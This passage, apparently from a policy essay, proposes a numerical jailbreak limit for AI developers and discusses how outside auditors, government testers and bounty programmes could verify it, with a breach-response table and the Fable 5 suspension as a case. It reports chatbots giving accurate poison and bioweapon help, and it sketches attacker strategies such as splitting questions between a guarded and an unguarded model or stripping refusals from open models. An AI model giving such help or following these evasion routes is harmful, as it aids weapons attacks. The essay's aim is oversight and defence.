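On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of real users had asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, and OpenAI told it that most of the requests concerned poisons.

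Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that biology and terrorism experts later reviewed conversations and judged some answers accurate and simple enough for a person with only high school biology. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report the users to US law enforcement, and no US law required it to. The company says its safeguards have since become "significantly stronger".

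Mediafax's Romanian summary of the *WSJ* report adds that people had sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok. People familiar with the exchanges couldn't tell whether the users were serious or testing the chatbots. At least one user doesn't sound like a tester, because they asked about a poison and also talked about killing their parents.

The account shows that monitoring can find people who ask for weapons help, which supports one of the replies to Habryka. But OpenAI suspended these users after ChatGPT had answered, and a suspended user may sign up again. Many of these users may not have needed a jailbreak. A target based on the number of new jailbreak methods would not cover answers given without one, so the developer should also test how often its model answers plain harmful requests, as xAI once promised to do.

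These users should not all be counted as attempted attackers. If there were 300, and one in a hundred was seriously planning a biological attack, that would mean three attempts a year, compared with ten in the earlier worked example. If one in ten was serious, there would be 30. We can't tell from the newspaper's account which figure is closer to the truth, and the account covers only people somebody noticed.

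### Moving to an easier model

An attacker who can't get an answer from one model can try another. FAR.AI's tests of four leading models found that two were much easier to jailbreak than the others. Suppose a well-guarded model has an open jailbreak 10 percent of the time, and an equally capable rival has one 60 percent of the time. If these periods are independent, someone who can use both models has an open jailbreak for at least one of them 64 percent of the time. If the first developer cut its model's figure from 10 percent to 1 percent, the attacker would still have one about 60 percent of the time.

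Attackers can also combine models. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had access to several at once and could compare their answers. An attacker could ask a strong, well-guarded model only the harmless-looking questions and take the rest to a weaker model that answers anything. The strong model's developer would record no jailbreak, even though its model had partly helped the attacker.

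Open-weight models are a bigger problem because their developers can't ban a user, watch how the model is used or patch a copy that someone has already downloaded. Once somebody finds a way to remove such a model's refusals, that method will always work on copies already downloaded.

This can also distort a target derived from added harm. In the earlier example, an unsafeguarded model raised the chance of success per 1,000 hours of work from 0.1 to 1 percent, which added 3,240 expected deaths a year. Suppose an open model already gives attackers a 0.8 percent chance. Against that baseline, the developer's own model would add only 720 expected deaths a year even without safeguards. The developer could remove every safeguard and stay within its limit of 1,000, although attackers using the open model would already cause 2,880 expected deaths a year. With the original baseline, which excludes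 AI, the developer would still need its safeguards.

Davies argued that safeguards on closed models still matter when strong open models exist, because they give defenders a head start and society some time to prepare. A strict target therefore does the most good before an open model offers the same help. If SecureBio's estimate is right, that period lasts about four months.

The developer should therefore test open and less guarded models on the same 40 questions and publish the date when one of them first gives comparable answers. After that date, the jailbreak count for the developer's own model still shows whether the developer kept its promise, but no longer indicates how hard it is for a determined attacker to get help.

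## Outside verification and what follows a missed target

The developer supplies nearly every number in the sample monthly report, and it would suffer most from unfavorable ones. Under the sample target, an outside panel can settle borderline cases, but only those it is shown. An outsider would need the records in this table to confirm the count.

| Record | What a verifier could check | What Anthropic has published |
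|---|---|---|
| Definition of a jailbreak | Whether staff apply it consistently to borderline cases | A definition in words, with no fixed pass mark |
| Monitoring logs | Whether staff missed or ignored suspicious conversations | Selected cases |
| Bounty record | Whether staff rejected reports that should have counted | The number of active hunters and the top reward, but not the number of jailbreaks |
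| Red team's hours | Whether testing has declined | Totals for some studies |
| Full threat model | Whether the test questions cover the steps that matter | A summary |

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report is redacted because, Anthropic explained, the full version contains company secrets, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that might still change. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the threat model and the test questions, but a poor reason to withhold the number of jailbreaks or how long each stayed open, as long as those figures are released after the fixes.

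Verifiers can also see material that the public can't. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its safety roadmap with all full-time employees, so showing such documents to a few vetted outsiders would add little risk of a leak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* has already drawn on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a Risk Report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. That review concerned AI that does AI research, but the same arrangement could work for checking a jailbreak count.

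Verifiers wouldn't have to repeat all the developer's work. Suppose the developer rejected 60 bounty reports in a year, six of them wrongly. A verifier who retested 20 at random would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one of the six. The verifier should also plant the test jailbreaks, since a developer that plants its own can choose ones its monitors are likely to catch.

### Government testers

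Government institutes don't depend on developers for their income, and some already test safeguards before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on the model before its launch. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams took part, and none found a universal jailbreak for hacking.

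These tests can't produce a monthly count, because they end when the model comes out. They can also miss faults in the way a company runs its model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about AI that escapes its developer's control, noting that risk can depend on whether monitors cover every deployment. In biology, for example, the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off for eleven months, and a test of the ordinary product wouldn't have revealed it.

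Governments may be able to do more after release. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. If the notices included dates, officials could check the published count against them. But Anthropic would still decide which jailbreaks were significant.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun work on these terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can remove a few kinds of information,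 such as customer data.

METR's access looks well suited to checking a jailbreak count, but SecureBio has more relevant expertise in biology. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, places SecureBio in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic could let SecureBio grade the disputed answers and METR publish the result.

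In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to show how often the public jailbreaks a released model.

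Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has some terms that a jailbreak audit could copy. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. A jailbreak auditor would also need the right to publish, in every case, whether the developer met its limits.

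Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo wrote the proposal for loss-of-control risks, but an evaluator could also falsify a claim such as "fewer than twelve jailbreaks in twelve months".

Independence is still a problem. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. The arrangement is also voluntary, so METR relies on Anthropic's continued cooperation.

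Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC report, says that OpenAI fired three employees in October. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a jailbreak missing from the company's count.

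### Researchers who report jailbreaks

People who find jailbreaks could expose a false count, but Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, argue in AI Frontiers that these people usually aren't free to talk. Among the leading developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI have concrete routes for reporting biological jailbreaks, and both require researchers to be admitted to a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers jailbreaks it has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, findings and communications. The companies grade the reports themselves, using rubrics that the researchers can't see.

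If a developer classified a universal jailbreak as minor, the person who found it might be unable to tell a government, another affected company or the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because a successful attack damages their reputation.

Reporting can be even harder at other companies. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google tells people to use the feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe a method or track a report. Gleave's organisation tests models for many developers and so has an interest in how such testing develops, but the confidentiality terms are in the companies' own rules.

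UK security agencies have been more positive about bounty programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes. They recommended a clear scope, an internal review before launch and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that handling reports takes a lot of work and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. Their support doesn't contradict the criticism of secrecy, because they left open how public such programmes should be.

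Giving every report a unique ID, as they suggest, would help with verification. If the finder kept a dated receipt, an auditor could check whether the report was missing from the developer's records.

Anthropic has more open rules for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can report one in Fable 5 without a confidentiality agreement, publish it once the timing is agreed, and tell other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay for reports, and its rules can't simply be copied for biology, where a published method might be used to get dangerous answers from other models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret but allowing a general description of the jailbreak to be published after it is fixed or a set waiting period has passed.

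They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and publish how often each model is jailbroken and how long fixes take. A developer couldn't lose or downgrade a report that the clearinghouse already had. Software security has had a similar body since 1988. A collection of working bioweapon jailbreaks would be an obvious target for theft, so the clearinghouse should delete the full prompts once the fixes hold.

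### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Its voluntary code of practice asks companies to define in advance what risk they will accept, to make safeguards robust enough against jailbreaks and, in most cases, to use outside evaluators. Neither document sets a maximum number of jailbreaks. The duty to report incidents generally applies only when someone has suffered serious harm, so it wouldn't show how many jailbreaks developers fixed before they caused such harm.

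Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. It is unclear whether auditors will have to judge safeguards against a numerical limit, but they could do so more easily if the developer had already adopted one.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This may discourage precise promises, because it is easier to show that a company exceeded a numerical limit than that it exceeded an "acceptable" level. A regulator could remove this advantage of vague wording by requiring every developer to publish a numerical limit, even if each chose its own.

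Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further. The Decoder reports that he has called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, including for biological weapons, and for a government agency that could block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks.

### Responding to a breach

A developer that misses a target should respond with steps it chose in advance. Anthropic's 2025 list of possible responses was explicitly not a commitment, so the steps below are an example based on the sample target.

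| What happens | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a new successful jailbreak | Patches the safeguards |
| There is no working patch after seven days | Tightens the filters that day, so that they block more borderline biology |
| The developer breaks any of the target's limits | Restricts advanced biology help to vetted users until testers have attacked the repaired safeguards for 3,000 hours without success |
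| The public can still get dangerous help despite the restriction | Withdraws the model until an outside panel confirms a fix |

#### Patch

Anthropic says it can often patch a jailbreak in 1 to 10 days. This is well within the one month that Clymer and colleagues assumed for a response, but taking ten days would leave no spare time under the sample target, which counts from the first known use.

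In the patching test described earlier, retraining cut the success rate of newer attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, or from about one success in 9 attempts to one in 190. This is strong evidence that a patch can stop related attacks. But people created the newer attacks before the retrained classifier existed, so the attacks weren't designed to get past it, whereas real attackers could test a patch and adapt.

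Retraining also raised the false-positive rate on one set of very hard biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. If each of eleven patches in a year raised the rate by the same amount, the classifier would wrongly block more than half of that set. A developer should therefore measure false positives after every patch.

#### Tighten

A developer can tighten its filters faster if it keeps a stricter version ready. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards and passed about 85 percent fewer requests to a weaker model. Restoring the old settings would make such transfers nearly seven times as common. That would frustrate many honest users, but it might be tolerable for a week.

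Stricter emergency settings won't necessarily stop a universal jailbreak, since a method that disguises dangerous questions well may get past both the normal and the emergency settings. The developer should therefore test known jailbreaks against the emergency settings before it needs to use them.

#### Restrict

If tightening the safeguards fails, the developer can send the public's advanced biology questions to a weaker model and let only vetted scientists put such questions to the strongest one. This leaves programmers and other customers unaffected. It also makes the scientists' accounts more valuable to steal, so the developer should monitor them more closely at the same time.

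The 3,000 hours in the table come from the earlier calculation, which assumed 1,000 attack hours a month and a limit of one jailbreak a month. Testers would complete those hours in less than a week at the pace of Anthropic's 2025 contest, but would need more than five weeks at the sample report's 2,400 hours a month. At the slower pace, a developer that wanted to lift the restriction quickly would have to pay for extra testing.

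#### Withdraw

Withdrawing the model is the surest way to stop people from using a jailbreak, but it also cuts off everyone else. It helps little if the developer's older models are still available and can give the same dangerous help.

### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what can happen without an agreed procedure. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

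The order came from the Commerce Department. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed this, and the law firm Steptoe cites reports of a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei.

The reason is less well documented. The order cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details. Anthropic first said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. It later said that the Amazon report had triggered the order, and that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This explanation is plausible, but it comes mainly from the company that the order affected.

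Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter aimed at the reported technique. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before the model returned.

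Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. This objection is persuasive if any narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a recall, because testers have found jailbreaks in every leading system they have seriously attacked. It is much less persuasive if the recall is for a universal jailbreak that the developer can't fix.

The Amazon finding wouldn't have counted under a cyber version of the sample target, because it didn't unlock most of the harmful tasks in the domain. A published target would have given both sides an agreed description of what had gone wrong and an agreed test for the model to pass before it could return, though it couldn't have prevented the government from acting.

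### When a target discourages reporting

A developer that has counted eleven jailbreaks has a strong reason not to find a twelfth. It could cut bounties, reject borderline reports or take weeks to confirm others. Fear of lawsuits strengthens this incentive, because a record of known jailbreaks could help someone who later sues the company for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this fear may already lead companies to leave reports unanswered.

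Researchers' incentives change as well. Some may stay silent if they think a report could get a useful model withdrawn. Others could exploit the limit by demanding far more than the normal bounty for a twelfth jailbreak, and a competitor could hold one back until disclosing it would hurt the developer most. Publishing the count a month late makes the limit harder to exploit, because outsiders don't know how close the developer is to reaching it.

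Hiding a jailbreak should cost the developer much more than reporting it. Suppose reporting a jailbreak would cost $10 million in lost business, and a hidden one has a 20 percent chance of being discovered. The penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $50 million for reporting to be cheaper on average. If better audits raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent, the penalty would only have to exceed $12.5 million.

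The response to an honestly reported breach should also be limited to making the model safer. If a twelfth jailbreak leads to a temporary restriction on biology and more testing, staff have less reason to hide it than if it leads to a fine and dismissals. The developer should publish the breach without blaming the team that found it.

The target needs a minimum detection rate. The sample target already forbids cuts to testing hours, but a developer could maintain those hours while assigning them to people who rarely find anything. The target could therefore include a promise that the developer's monitors will catch at least half of the jailbreaks that outsiders plant. A developer that stopped looking would then miss the detection minimum, even if its count of jailbreaks was zero.

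Finders should be able to send a copy of their report to the outside panel when they send it to the developer. Confidentiality agreements would have to allow this and let finders appeal to an independent expert if the developer rejected their report. Employees also need to be able to contact the panel without asking a manager. The panel could then publish how many of the developer's decisions it overturned, which would show whether the developer tends to reject valid reports.
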